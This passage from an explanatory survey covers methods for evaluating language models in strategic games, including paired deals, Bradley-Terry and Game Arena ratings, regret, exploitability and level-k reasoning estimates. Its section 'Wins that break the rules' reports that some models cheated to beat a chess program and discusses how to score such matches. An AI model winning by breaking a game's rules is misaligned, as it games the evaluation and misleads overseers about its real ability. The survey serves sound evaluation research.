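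The program resamples pairs rather than single deals because the two deals in a pair aren't independent, since cards that help a model in one deal hurt it in the other. Drawing deals separately would split up the pairs and bring back the luck that the design had removed, making the intervals too wide.

The bootstrap keeps the 50 games fixed, so the intervals don't reflect the choice of games. Shadarevian and colleagues tested the effect of that choice by refitting the leaderboard on random subsets of the games. With 12 games, the median rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.94. With five games, the median was 0.89, but one subset in twenty gave 0.68 or less. A benchmark with few games can therefore produce a misleading order even if it has thousands of matches.

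### GENSTRAT's leaderboard

The full tournament has 20,206 paired deals. Nine of the twelve models played all the others in their group in April and May 2026. The three marked with a dagger joined in September and played only three to five opponents each, so their intervals are wider.

| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra† | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
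| Gemini 3.8 Flash† | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1† | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
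| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The table is more reliable for dividing the models into tiers than for ranking them exactly. The data don't show whether GPT-6 Astra is stronger than the next three models, but Llama 3.3 70B is two chips behind the next weakest model, a bigger gap than the one between first place and eleventh. The strengths also predict the results of individual pairings reasonably well. According to the table, GPT-6 Astra should beat Llama by 3.28 chips, and it won by 3.20 in the 160 pairs they played.

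When Shadarevian and colleagues fitted an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to wins and losses from the same tournament, leaving out ties, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.77 with this one. Counting wins favours models that win often but by small amounts. For example, a player who wins one chip in 70% of deals and loses four in the other 30% would rank well on wins but poorly on chips, because they lose half a chip per deal on average.

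The disagreement probably comes from how models win and lose within a game rather than from differences in stakes between games. When the researchers divided each game's margins by its typical variation, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97).

Margins are the right score here because the models' instructions were to maximize their expected chips. A model that follows those instructions will sometimes accept many small losses for a few large gains, and ranking by wins would penalize it for that. In general, evaluators should choose the score before the tournament and tell the models what it is.

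### Running a leaderboard continuously

A one-off tournament goes out of date as soon as developers release new models, and replaying every pairing is expensive. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, handle both problems in Game Arena. By November 2026 the system had rated 39 models in ten games, including chess, checkers, heads-up poker, a bargaining game and a team word game similar to Codenames.

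The scheduler decides which matches to play. Within each game, every pair of models starts with a target of T matches in each playing order. T is 20 in most games, 40 in bargaining and Four in a Row, and 100 in poker, where one match is 100 hands. Every four minutes or so, the scheduler fits a Bradley-Terry model to the finished matches and calculates how confident it can be about which of two models is stronger:

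q = Φ(|d| / √V)

Here d is the estimated difference in strength, V is its variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A q of 0.5 means the scheduler has no idea which is stronger, and a q close to 1 means it is nearly certain. Up to 0.95 the target stays at T. Above that it falls to

T × (1 − x³), rounded down, where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

With T = 100, the target is 78 matches at q = 0.98 and 48 at q = 0.99. If later results make the order less certain, the target rises again. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

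The scheduler reduced the number of matches by 61.7%, to 147,015 from the 384,200 that would have been needed if every pair that met had played to its limit. Plomecka and colleagues correct this figure because, in the two team games, the scheduler counted each two-against-two match as four separate results, which overstated the certainty of the results and made it stop too soon. In the other eight games, the saving was 61.9%. If a corrected scheduler had played every team-game pair to the limit, the total saving would still have been 53.3%, and Plomecka and colleagues project that it would have been about 58.9%.

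These percentages depend on the limits, which Plomecka and colleagues chose for practical reasons rather than by calculating how many matches they needed. Lower limits would have made the saving smaller. The saving was still considerable, since the matches cost about $1.44 million and would have cost $3.81 million at the limits. Poker accounted for nearly three quarters of the spending.

A better test is whether the shorter schedule produces the same ranking. Plomecka and colleagues had a complete chess tournament from earlier in the project, with 18 models and 6,120 games, and replayed the scheduler on its records. The scheduler used 1,462 games on average and ordered 98.9% of the model pairs the same way as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs got 97.9% right. The scheduler also found the same top five in all 200 replays, compared with 54.5% for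 even spreading. But its ratings were no closer to those of the full tournament: the typical error was 36 points, compared with 34 for even spreading. The scheduler is therefore good for ranking the models but no better than even spreading for measuring the gaps between them. Plomecka and colleagues could run this check only for chess.

To combine the ten games, the system reduces each match to a win, a draw or a loss between two models. Both members of a team are copies of the same model, so there is no need to decide which teammate deserves the credit. The system then weights each result by 1/N, where N is the number of results from that game, so that every game counts equally. Without these weights, poker would count more than three times as much as chess because the models played more of it.

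A single Bradley-Terry fit then gives each model one rating. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). GPT-6 Luna is last with 78. The order of the leading models is fairly robust. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the games, and five of them gave the same top four.

Reducing each match to a win, loss or draw makes very different games comparable, but it discards the size of each result. This probably matters little in poker, where the better player usually leads after 100 hands. It matters more in bargaining, because a deal that is good for both sides and a deal that is poor for both can both be scored as draws.

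A single rating also hides large differences between games. The overall ratings imply that Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 88% against GPT-6 Luna. Their chess ratings differ by almost 1,200 points, which implies a score of 99.9% in chess.

Game Arena also repeats each random set-up with the models' positions swapped. Taking these pairs into account made the intervals 12% narrower in bargaining and 10% narrower in poker. Pairing therefore gives the same precision with about a fifth fewer matches, compared with half as many in the example above.

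The third part of the system is a skill profile. Fifteen AI researchers who specialize in games or are keen players rated how much each game demands of six abilities: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning and language. Chess scored 4.9 out of 5 for planning, and poker scored 4.9 for uncertainty. A model's profile is an average of its game results, weighted by these ratings.

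The profiles can distinguish models with similar ratings. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 247 and 243 points in the first release. Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 matches in checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and the connection game Lines of Action, but lost all eight of their chess games. Sol won 118 of 200 poker matches and did better at bargaining.

But the names of these skills can mislead. A high score for social reasoning means that the model wins games the raters consider social. It doesn't show whether the model thought about its opponent. Some of the game ratings are also less reliable, since only three people rated Lines of Action and only four rated Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, and they agreed rather poorly. Finally, the system rescales each skill so that the best model in the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which means a model's profile can change when another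 model joins.

Updates to the harness can also change ratings. Eight models played again after one update, and all of them gained between 21 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 46 to 147, and its gain was larger than the gap between fourth and thirteenth place on the current leaderboard. The 15 models that hadn't changed moved by at most 27 points in either direction and kept almost the same order.

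### The opponent field

One of GENSTRAT's simpler games shows how much a model's rating can depend on its opponents. The game has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and an announcement reveals who holds the queen. If the opponent bets, the player with the queen has to decide whether the opponent has the king or is bluffing with the jack. At equilibrium, players always bet the king and bluff with the jack 9 times in 13, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen.

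GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out in their reasoning traces. But hardly any player bluffed in the tournament, so GPT-5.4 happened to be right to fold its queens. Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which always calls with the queen, and lost six chips each time. Astra's strength in this game was −0.95, although it leads the overall table. With so few matches, the low figure could be due to chance, but it is clear enough why bluffing against Llama loses chips. The same bluffs would have won chips against opponents who fold their queens.

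The mix of opponents also affects ratings that combine many games. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model from Game Arena and adding it back, with a scheduler that gave it fewer one-sided matches than it had actually played. The three top-ranked models ended up 61 to 71 points below their actual ratings. The change in matches caused the drop, not sampling error. A single strength value per model can't exactly fit results from ten different games, so the best-fitting value depends on which matches are included.

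Near-copies of a model cause a related problem, and developers often release several similar models. Suppose a pool has three players: one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Each wins half of its matches against the other two, so they are equal. Then a second scissors player joins, and a match between the two scissors players counts as a draw.

| Player | Win rate in a pool of three | After adding another scissors |
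|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% |
| Paper | 50% | 33% |
| Scissors | 50% | 50% |

Rock now leads the table, although no player's skill has changed. Nash averaging, which *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes, avoids this problem by treating the choice of a player as a game and deriving the ratings from its equilibrium. The two scissors players then share the weight that one had before, and all the players' ratings stay equal. *Deviation Ratings* proposes another method that avoids the problem. Both methods are worth considering when a pool contains many model versions from one developer.

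### Cycles

In the rock, paper and scissors example, each player beats one rival and loses to another, which no single scale can represent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one chip, GENSTRAT's regression gives all three a strength of zero and wrongly predicts that every match will be even.

It is hard to say how often language models form such cycles. For each of their board games, Zhou and colleagues drew a chart with an arrow from the winner to the loser of every match, then counted the loops. They found an average of 93 in the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and 8 in chess, and took the loops as a sign that the models' play is unstable. But each pair met only once per tournament, so the loops are weak evidence of real cycles. If 20 identical players decided every match by tossing a coin, the chart would contain 285 three-player loops on average.

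GENSTRAT has far more matches per pair, and its results also contain a loop. Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.4 by 0.44 chips, GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.45, and Sonnet beat Fable by 0.08. Fable's win over GPT-5.4 goes against the ranking, but it is based on only 80 pairs of deals and isn't statistically significant. The higher-ranked model won 41 of the tournament's 47 pairings, and none of the six exceptions was significant, so a single scale seems to describe these models well enough.

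That may not hold for other games. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tested many sets of real game results and found that they often deviate significantly from the Bradley-Terry model. Even so, Elo frequently predicted results better than more complex methods that try to capture these deviations. The complex methods did better when players had met many times, presumably because they have more quantities to estimate and so need more data. According to the paper, Elo can also rank players inconsistently depending on who plays whom, even when there are no cycles in the data. It therefore helps to publish the head-to-head results next to the ratings, so that readers can check whether one number per model is a fair summary.

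### Wins that break the rules

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported that some language models tried to beat a strong chess program by breaking the rules. If the harness doesn't detect the cheating, a match won this way counts as an ordinary win in every score described above.

Evaluators who find such matches have to decide how to score them. Suppose a model wins four of ten matches fairly, loses three, and wins the last three by breaking the rules when it was about to lose. Its win rate is 70% if the evaluator accepts all the wins, 57% if the evaluator deletes the three rule-breaking matches, and 40% if they count as losses. Deleting them makes the model look stronger than it is, because it removes matches that the model was losing. Counting them as losses is more accurate here, but a model that cheats then gets the same rating as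 one that plays honestly and loses. Evaluators should therefore report the number of rule-breaking matches in a separate column.

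## Scoring single moves against best play and against models of human play

A match result reflects many decisions and a good deal of luck, so evaluators can learn more from the same games by scoring each move separately. They can measure how much worse a move was than the best one available, or estimate how many steps of reasoning about other players would lead someone to choose it. Both scores depend on an assumption about the opponent.

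### Regret

The regret of a move is the expected payoff that a player gives up by making it:

regret(a) = Q(best move) − Q(a)

Q(a) is the player's expected payoff after move a, given what the player can see and an assumption about how the game continues. A move's regret is the highest Q among the available moves minus Q(a), so the best move has zero regret. Because Q averages over the cards the opponent might hold, a call that was the best move has zero regret even if it loses.

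Kuhn poker, with its three cards and one-chip bets, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. Folding gives up the chip already in the pot, for a payoff of −1. Calling wins two chips if the opponent is bluffing with the jack and loses two if the opponent has the king. If a share b of the opponent's bets are bluffs, calling earns

2b − 2(1 − b) = 4b − 2

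| Opponent | Share of bets that are bluffs | Payoff from calling | Payoff from folding | Regret of calling | Regret of folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plays the equilibrium | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always bets the jack and the king | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Calling is a one-chip mistake against the first opponent but the best move against the last, and neither choice is wrong against the equilibrium player. A regret figure therefore means little unless the evaluator states the assumed opponent.

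The evaluator must also make an assumption about the player's own later moves, usually that they will be perfect, and this can penalize a sensible choice. Suppose a simple line of play is worth one chip and a complicated line is worth two if played perfectly, but the model would lose 1.5 chips through mistakes in the complicated line. The simple line is better for this model, but the evaluator still assigns it a regret of one chip.

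### Exploitability

A strategy can have zero regret against an equilibrium opponent and still be easy to beat. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player checks every hand and, if the opponent then bets, calls with the king and folds everything else. None of these moves has any regret against the equilibrium, because calling and folding with the queen earn the same. When both players play perfectly, the second player earns an average of 1/18 of a chip per deal. But an opponent who notices the first player's strategy can raise that average to 1/6 by bluffing with every jack.

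The difference, 1/9 of a chip, is the strategy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can earn against it above the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero. To calculate exploitability, an evaluator needs to know what the model would do in every situation, including those that never came up in its matches, whereas calculating regret requires only a record of the moves it made.

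### Perfect play in GENSTRAT's solved games

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 GENSTRAT games, 26 exactly and one with negligible error. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies, taking both seats of each deal. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28), while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips a deal (0.46 to 1.32). To break even against this opponent, a model must play a best response on almost every move. However, the frontier models' interval includes losses of up to 0.24 chips a deal, so scores for single moves are a more sensitive test.

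For 24 of the solved games, the researchers also calculated the regret of all 66,306 decisions that models made in the tournament, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of each deal. The table gives the share of moves with no regret.

| Models | Easiest third of games | Hardest third of games |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 98% | 93% |
| Weakest | 89% | 69% |

The right-hand column covers only two of the 16 hardest games. If the unsolved ones are harder still, the models probably make more mistakes in them than the table shows. GPT-6 Astra was the exception to the decline. It chose a zero-regret move 99.1% of the time overall and at least 98.6% of the time in every third, while most other frontier models dropped to between 87% and 95% on the hardest games.

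The share of zero-regret moves doesn't measure how large the mistakes are. A model that errs on one move in ten and loses 0.1 chips each time loses an average of 0.01 chips per move. Another that errs on one move in fifty but loses two chips each time loses an average of 0.04. The second model has a higher share of zero-regret moves but a larger average loss, so it makes sense to report both measures.

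### Playing at random when the equilibrium does

In some situations, every optimal strategy chooses between actions at random. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times in such situations and measured how far its answers were from the equilibrium mix. If the equilibrium strategy is to bet 70% of the time and a model always bets, the distance is 0.3. They then subtracted the distance that a player following the equilibrium mix would show by chance in ten answers, so a score of zero means the model is indistinguishable from such a player.

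GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium's mix of actions, with a score of 0.07, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.39. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.19 and changed its answer in only 9% of the situations. The strongest models nearly always chose the action that the equilibrium uses more often. Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that no model mixes the way the equilibrium does. That may be slightly too strong, because GPT-5.4's interval reaches zero. Three of Google's models had a fixed random seed that made them repeat their answers, so their high scores aren't comparable with the other models' scores.

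Being predictable loses little in these games. If Astra played every other move at equilibrium, a best-responding opponent could gain about 0.02 chips a deal from the way it handles these situations. On the same assumption, the opponent could gain 0.06 from the top tier on average and 0.13 from the weakest models. Predictable players can lose much more in other games, such as matching pennies, where a player who always shows heads loses a coin every round to an opponent who knows it.

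### When equilibrium reasoning loses chips

Three-card game 4968 shows the limits of the equilibrium as a standard. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama in this game. The equilibrium strategy sometimes bluffs with a jack, so Astra's bluff had zero regret against an equilibrium opponent, but it was a losing bet against Llama, which always calls with the queen.

DeepSeek V3.1 also called every time with the queen. In its trace, it calculated that calling was profitable by assuming that a player who bets is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. That would be true if players bet every jack, but hardly anyone bluffed in this tournament.

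Neither model could have learned from experience how its opponent played, because every match was a single deal against an unidentified opponent. An evaluator could calculate the regret of Astra's bluff against the equilibrium, against Llama or against the average of all opponents in the tournament. The average is probably the fairest standard for a model that cannot tell whom it is facing, although it will change when new models join. Shadarevian and colleagues likewise say that whether a model's prior belief about its opponent counts as a failure depends on the set of opponents.

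### Engine-based loss in chess

Chess has no hidden cards, and chess engines play far better than people, so evaluators can use an engine's judgement as an estimate of best play. The usual score is centipawn loss, where 100 centipawns are worth about one pawn. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, define it as

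loss = evaluation before the move − evaluation after it, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1,000

Both evaluations are from the point of view of the player who moves. This measure is a form of regret that assumes the opponent plays like the engine, here Stockfish 17.1 looking 30 half-moves ahead. A trap that would fool most people but not Stockfish therefore counts as a mistake.

The researchers compared 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves and 500 with the pieces scattered over the board. Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, lost an average of 14 centipawns in the common positions, 207 after random moves and 729 in the scattered positions. Illegal moves account for most of the last figure. Each counts as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, and Gemini made one in 51.6% of the scattered positions, which contributes 516 of the 729. Evaluators who want to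 measure strategy should report illegal moves separately, because they have little to do with choosing between good and bad moves.

More reasoning helped. With a moderate reasoning setting, GPT-5 lost an average of only 12 centipawns in common positions, but 299 in scattered ones. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered positions may be harder as well as less familiar, and that they had no human players for comparison. Current models are considerably newer than the ones they tested.

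A loss of one pawn matters much more in a level game than in one that a player is already winning. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) therefore uses a formula from the chess site Lichess to convert an evaluation of c centipawns into a chance of winning. The formula simplifies to

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

Going from level to 100 centipawns behind lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to 41%, while going from 1,000 centipawns ahead to 900 lowers it only from 97.5% to 96.5%. *LLM CHESS* (2025) counts a drop of 10 percentage points as an inaccuracy, 20 as a mistake and 30 as a blunder, so neither move would count as an error.

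### Levels of reasoning

Regret measures how much worse a move was than the best available move, but not how the player chose it. Economists have tried to infer human players' reasoning from their choices, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

The standard example is a guessing game, often called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Players who give no thought to the others pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A player who expects that average picks two thirds of it, or 33.3. Someone who expects the others to pick 33.3 picks 22.2, the next step gives 14.8, and so on down to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

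In the level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't reason about others, and a player at each higher level best responds to players exactly one level below. In this game, a level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ. According to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), people most often play at level 1 or 2.

A higher level isn't always better. Suppose ten people guess 35 on average. An eleventh player who knew this should guess about 22.6, which would be two thirds of the average of all eleven guesses. The equilibrium guess of 0 would miss the target by about 21.

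The level-k model assumes that players expect everyone else to be at the same level. The cognitive hierarchy model drops this assumption, so a player who takes k steps expects a mixture of people who take fewer. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

fₖ = τᵏ e^(−τ) / k!

The parameter τ is the average number of steps. With τ = 1.5, a two-step player believes that 40% of the others pick at random and 60% take one step. That player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. *General Social Agents* (2025) notes that, in the usual estimate from human experiments, one step is the most common number and 90% of players take between zero and three.

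Both models assume that players calculate perfectly once they have formed a belief. Quantal response models allow for mistakes, which become rarer as the payoff they lose increases. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(λU), where U is its expected payoff and λ is the player's precision. Players choose at random when λ = 0 and nearly always choose the best action when λ is very high. If two actions have expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and λ is 1, players choose the better one 82% of the time.

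### A noisy model with limited depth

Jia and colleagues combined the two ideas. In their formula, the probability of action a is

p(a) = Σₖ fₖ × exp(γ k Uₖ(a)) / Σ_b exp(γ k Uₖ(b))

Here fₖ is the Poisson share of players at level k, and Uₖ(a) is the expected payoff of a for a player who believes the others are a mixture of lower levels. The second sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter γ sets the precision, and because the formula multiplies it by k, deeper thinkers also make fewer mistakes.

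In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a level-0 player tosses a coin. A level-1 player expects its opponent to do that, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting has one of 3. With γ = 1, this player defects 82% of the time. If τ is also 1, a level-2 player expects an even mixture of levels 0 and 1 and defects 94% of the time. To estimate a model's depth, the researchers look for the values of τ and γ that make its choices most probable.

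Jia and colleagues tested 22 models on 13 small games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and games in which a player doesn't know the exact payoffs. Each model played each game 30 times and had to answer with only the number of a row or column. OpenAI's o3-mini had the greatest estimated depth of reasoning in seven games, o1 in six and DeepSeek-R1 in five, counting ties. In a game from a 1994 experiment with people, six models had a greater estimated depth than the human players. They caution that a higher score isn't necessarily better, since a business may want a model that reasons as its customers do.

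Many of the depths appear unreliable, judging by the paper's own tables of fit. When γ is zero, players at every level choose at random, so the formula makes the same prediction whatever τ is. In one of the games with uncertain payoffs, five models share the top depth of 4.225. For at least three of them (o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus), the estimate of γ is 0.000 and the formula fits no better than chance. GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5 have this problem in 12 of the 13 games, so their depths in those games are meaningless.

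Because of the same problem, one of the study's comparisons can't show whether asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step increased its depth in a competitive game. The estimated depth rose from 1.13 to 4.26, the largest gain in that game, but the starting figure comes from a fit with γ at 0.000.

A model can choose consistently and still get a chance-level fit. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting has the higher expected payoff at every level above zero, so the formula can never make cooperation the more likely choice. If a model cooperated in all 30 trials, the best fit would describe its choices as random.

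Even a good fit may not determine the depth of reasoning. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, o1 and o3-mini both have a nearly perfect fit, yet their estimated depths are 0.143 and 3.352. Players at all levels above zero have the same best choice in this game, so it is impossible to tell from their choices whether they thought one step ahead or five. The lower estimate also contradicts the published formula. With τ = 0.143, about 87% of players would be at level 0, and no choice could have a probability above 57%, which is too low for a nearly perfect fit.

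In the basic competitive game, o1 scored the highest depth in the study, 4.741. Jia and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it compared the worst outcome of each row and picked the row with the least bad one. This is a reasonable precaution, but it requires no belief about what the opponent thinks.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to check because its row and DeepSeek-V3's appear to be swapped between tables. Other estimates may still be informative if they come from games where the levels predict different choices and the formula fits well. A ranking by depth that includes all the estimates doesn't separate these from the rest.

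### Comparing models with people

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used three games from economics in which different levels of reasoning usually lead to different choices. They compared three standard models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models (o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), which were trained to work through a problem before answering. Each model gave 100 independent sets of answers, and the human data came from earlier experiments.

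The games were the following:

- **The beauty contest**, with 11 players and a target of two thirds of the average. Variants changed the target or the number of players.
- **A two-person guessing game**, in which each player has a range of permitted numbers and tries to match a multiple of the other's guess. The ranges and multiples differ between players and over 16 rounds.
- **The 11–20 game**, in which two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Level 0 asks for 20, level 1 for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on.

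The two-person game separates the levels well. In one round, the first player picks a number from 100 to 900 and tries to match half of the second player's number. The second player picks from 100 to 500 and tries to match one and a half times the first player's number. The first player's guesses at levels 0 to 5 are 500, 150, 250, 112.5, 187.5 and 100. These go up and down, so a player can't get them right by continuing a simple pattern.

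Before this game, Kader and Lee asked the models for the best reply to a stated number. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got nearly all of these questions wrong, so they excluded both models. This precaution is useful because a model that can't calculate a best response will appear to reason shallowly, whatever it predicts its opponent will do.

The table gives the estimates of τ, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model.

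| Game | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | o1 | Claude 4 thinking | Gemini 2.0 thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the average, 11 players | 2.39 | 2.87 | 0.86 | 4.42 | 4.00 | 2.46 | 0.00 |
| Two thirds of the average, 2 players | 0.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 7.09 | 2.33 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| Four thirds of the average, 11 players | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
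| Two-person guessing game | – | 0.69 | – | 2.84 | 1.94 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 11–20 game | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.21 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that reasoning models have much greater strategic depth than standard models and often exceed people. The table supports the first claim for the beauty contest with a target of two thirds and for the two-person guessing game. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. In the two-person game, the 95% intervals for o1 (1.78 to 4.08) and people (0.81 to 3.00) overlap considerably. In the 11–20 game, people did better than every model on this measure.

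The human benchmark is also unstable. It is 0.00 in the basic beauty contest but 3.01 in a variant that doesn't state the number of players, though the two figures come from different groups of people. An average of zero steps is hard to reconcile with the common finding that people take one or two, so the statistical fit may be at fault. A similar problem appears in the 11–20 game, where the level-k model puts Gemini 2.0 at or above the human level, while the cognitive hierarchy model gives it a τ of 1.00, compared with 3.14 for people. Kader and Lee explain that Gemini's answers form two separate clusters, which a Poisson distribution can't fit well.

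The greatest estimated depth in the table, 7.09 for o1, comes from the two-player beauty contest, the game that requires the least reasoning about others. The smaller number always wins in that version, so a player can choose 0 without predicting what the opponent will do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out that no such safe choice exists with more than two players.

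All the models did poorly when the target was four thirds of the average. The chain of reasoning then goes up instead of down, from 50 to 66.7 and 88.9, and reaches the maximum of 100 at the third step. This should be easier, since it takes fewer steps to reach the equilibrium. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly seen the downward version in their training data and couldn't adapt. This is plausible, but people also scored only 0.36, and an earlier human experiment with a similar target produced an estimate of zero, so the upward version may just be harder to think about.

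Kader and Lee also had each model play ten rounds of the beauty contest in a group with ten copies of itself and see the results after each round. When the target was two thirds of the average, every model except Gemini 1.5 ended up guessing close to zero, which Kader and Lee interpret as learning. However, the models didn't need to reason any more deeply to get there. If everyone starts at 50 and then uses one step of reasoning each round, guessing two thirds of the last average, the guesses fall to 1.3 by the tenth round.

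### Reasoning, recall or a belief about others

Suppose a model guesses 22 in the beauty contest. It may have reasoned two steps ahead, or it may have learned from published experiments that numbers near 22 often win. It may also have reasoned all the way to zero and concluded that the other players wouldn't. A guess of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have recalled it from textbooks, which give it as the solution.

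Some researchers try to make recall harder by changing the wording. For example, *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) disguised the description of the beauty contest. A model might still recognize the type of game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that language models do this, retrieving a level of reasoning that suits the type of game instead of working one out from the specific game.

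Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, changed the games so that every level up to the highest one tested must lead to a different action. They show that a negotiation game used in earlier work fails this test. Suppose two players each claim some of six apples and get nothing if the claims add up to more than six. If a level-0 player claims four, level 1 claims the remaining two, and level 2 then claims four again, so an observer can't distinguish level 2 from level 0.

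One of the new games has five players in a ring, who each choose a number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus 10 for choosing exactly three less than the neighbour on the left and 3 for choosing exactly seven more than the neighbour on the right. Starting from 20, the best choices at successive levels are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that keeps subtracting three will go wrong at the fourth step. The other three games are versions of well-known ones, with payoffs set so that every level up to 10 leads to a different action. In the 11–20 game, the new numbers also mean the published solution is no longer optimal.

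Zhang and Sarkar told four models the opponent's level and checked whether they replied one level higher, at levels from 1 to 10. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 71% to 93% of answers exactly right, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 41% to 54% exactly right, but at least 91% of its answers were within one level. It calculated the individual steps correctly but tended to stop one step early.

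These models can therefore follow a long chain of best responses when its required length is known. For opponents above level 4, the prompt stated the level, so the model only had to count and calculate. If such a model makes a shallow choice in an ordinary beauty contest, the choice may reflect a prediction that the other players will stop early rather than an inability to reason further.

The models did much worse in some games when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 earlier moves. Even with the least random opponents, they chose the exact target action in 81% to 91% of trials in the modified 11–20 game, 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game. But Zhang and Sarkar accept only the best reply to an opponent who plays at that level without randomness. The 30 moves did vary, and the most profitable reply to varied play can be different.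 In the auction, where every bidder pays and only the highest bidder wins, it may be worth bidding a little more in case the opponent does too. Between 78% and 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the target, so some apparent errors may have been sensible.

To measure a model's expectations, an evaluator can ask it to predict the other players' choices before it moves. If the aim is only to know how well the model would do against people, the evaluator can score its choice against recorded human choices without estimating its depth of reasoning. Against the ten people who guess 35 on average, a guess of 22 misses the target by about half a point and a guess of 0 misses it by 21.

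## Checking intermediate steps, predictions and revisions

When evaluators estimate depth of reasoning from a player's moves, they are inferring what the player was thinking. They can get more direct evidence by asking the model questions during the game or recording what it does after a failure. If the questions have right answers and the behaviour can be counted, evaluators don't have to judge the model's prose.

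### Questions with computed answers

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) splits each decision in eight games into two or three smaller questions, called subproblems. The prompt explains the rules, gives strategy advice from experienced players and tells the model to answer the subproblems in a fixed format before it moves. A program then works out the right answers from the position and compares them with the model's.

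Pong, the early arcade game, is the simplest example. Each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the subproblems are:

1. In which direction is the ball moving?
2. How high will the ball be when it reaches your paddle?

Suppose the ball is at a height of 30, is 40 units away from the paddle, and moves 4 units towards it and 3 units up at each step. It will arrive after ten steps. Without a wall, it would arrive at a height of 60, but if there is a wall at 50, it bounces and arrives at 40. A model that predicts 60 has not accounted for the wall. If its paddle is at 20, the model will still correctly move it up, so the error is visible only in the predicted height.

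Lin and colleagues score about half of the subproblems by accuracy, but this doesn't work when one answer is nearly always right. In Connect Four, for example, a player rarely has a winning move, so a model that always answers "none" would be accurate most of the time. For such questions they use the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses)

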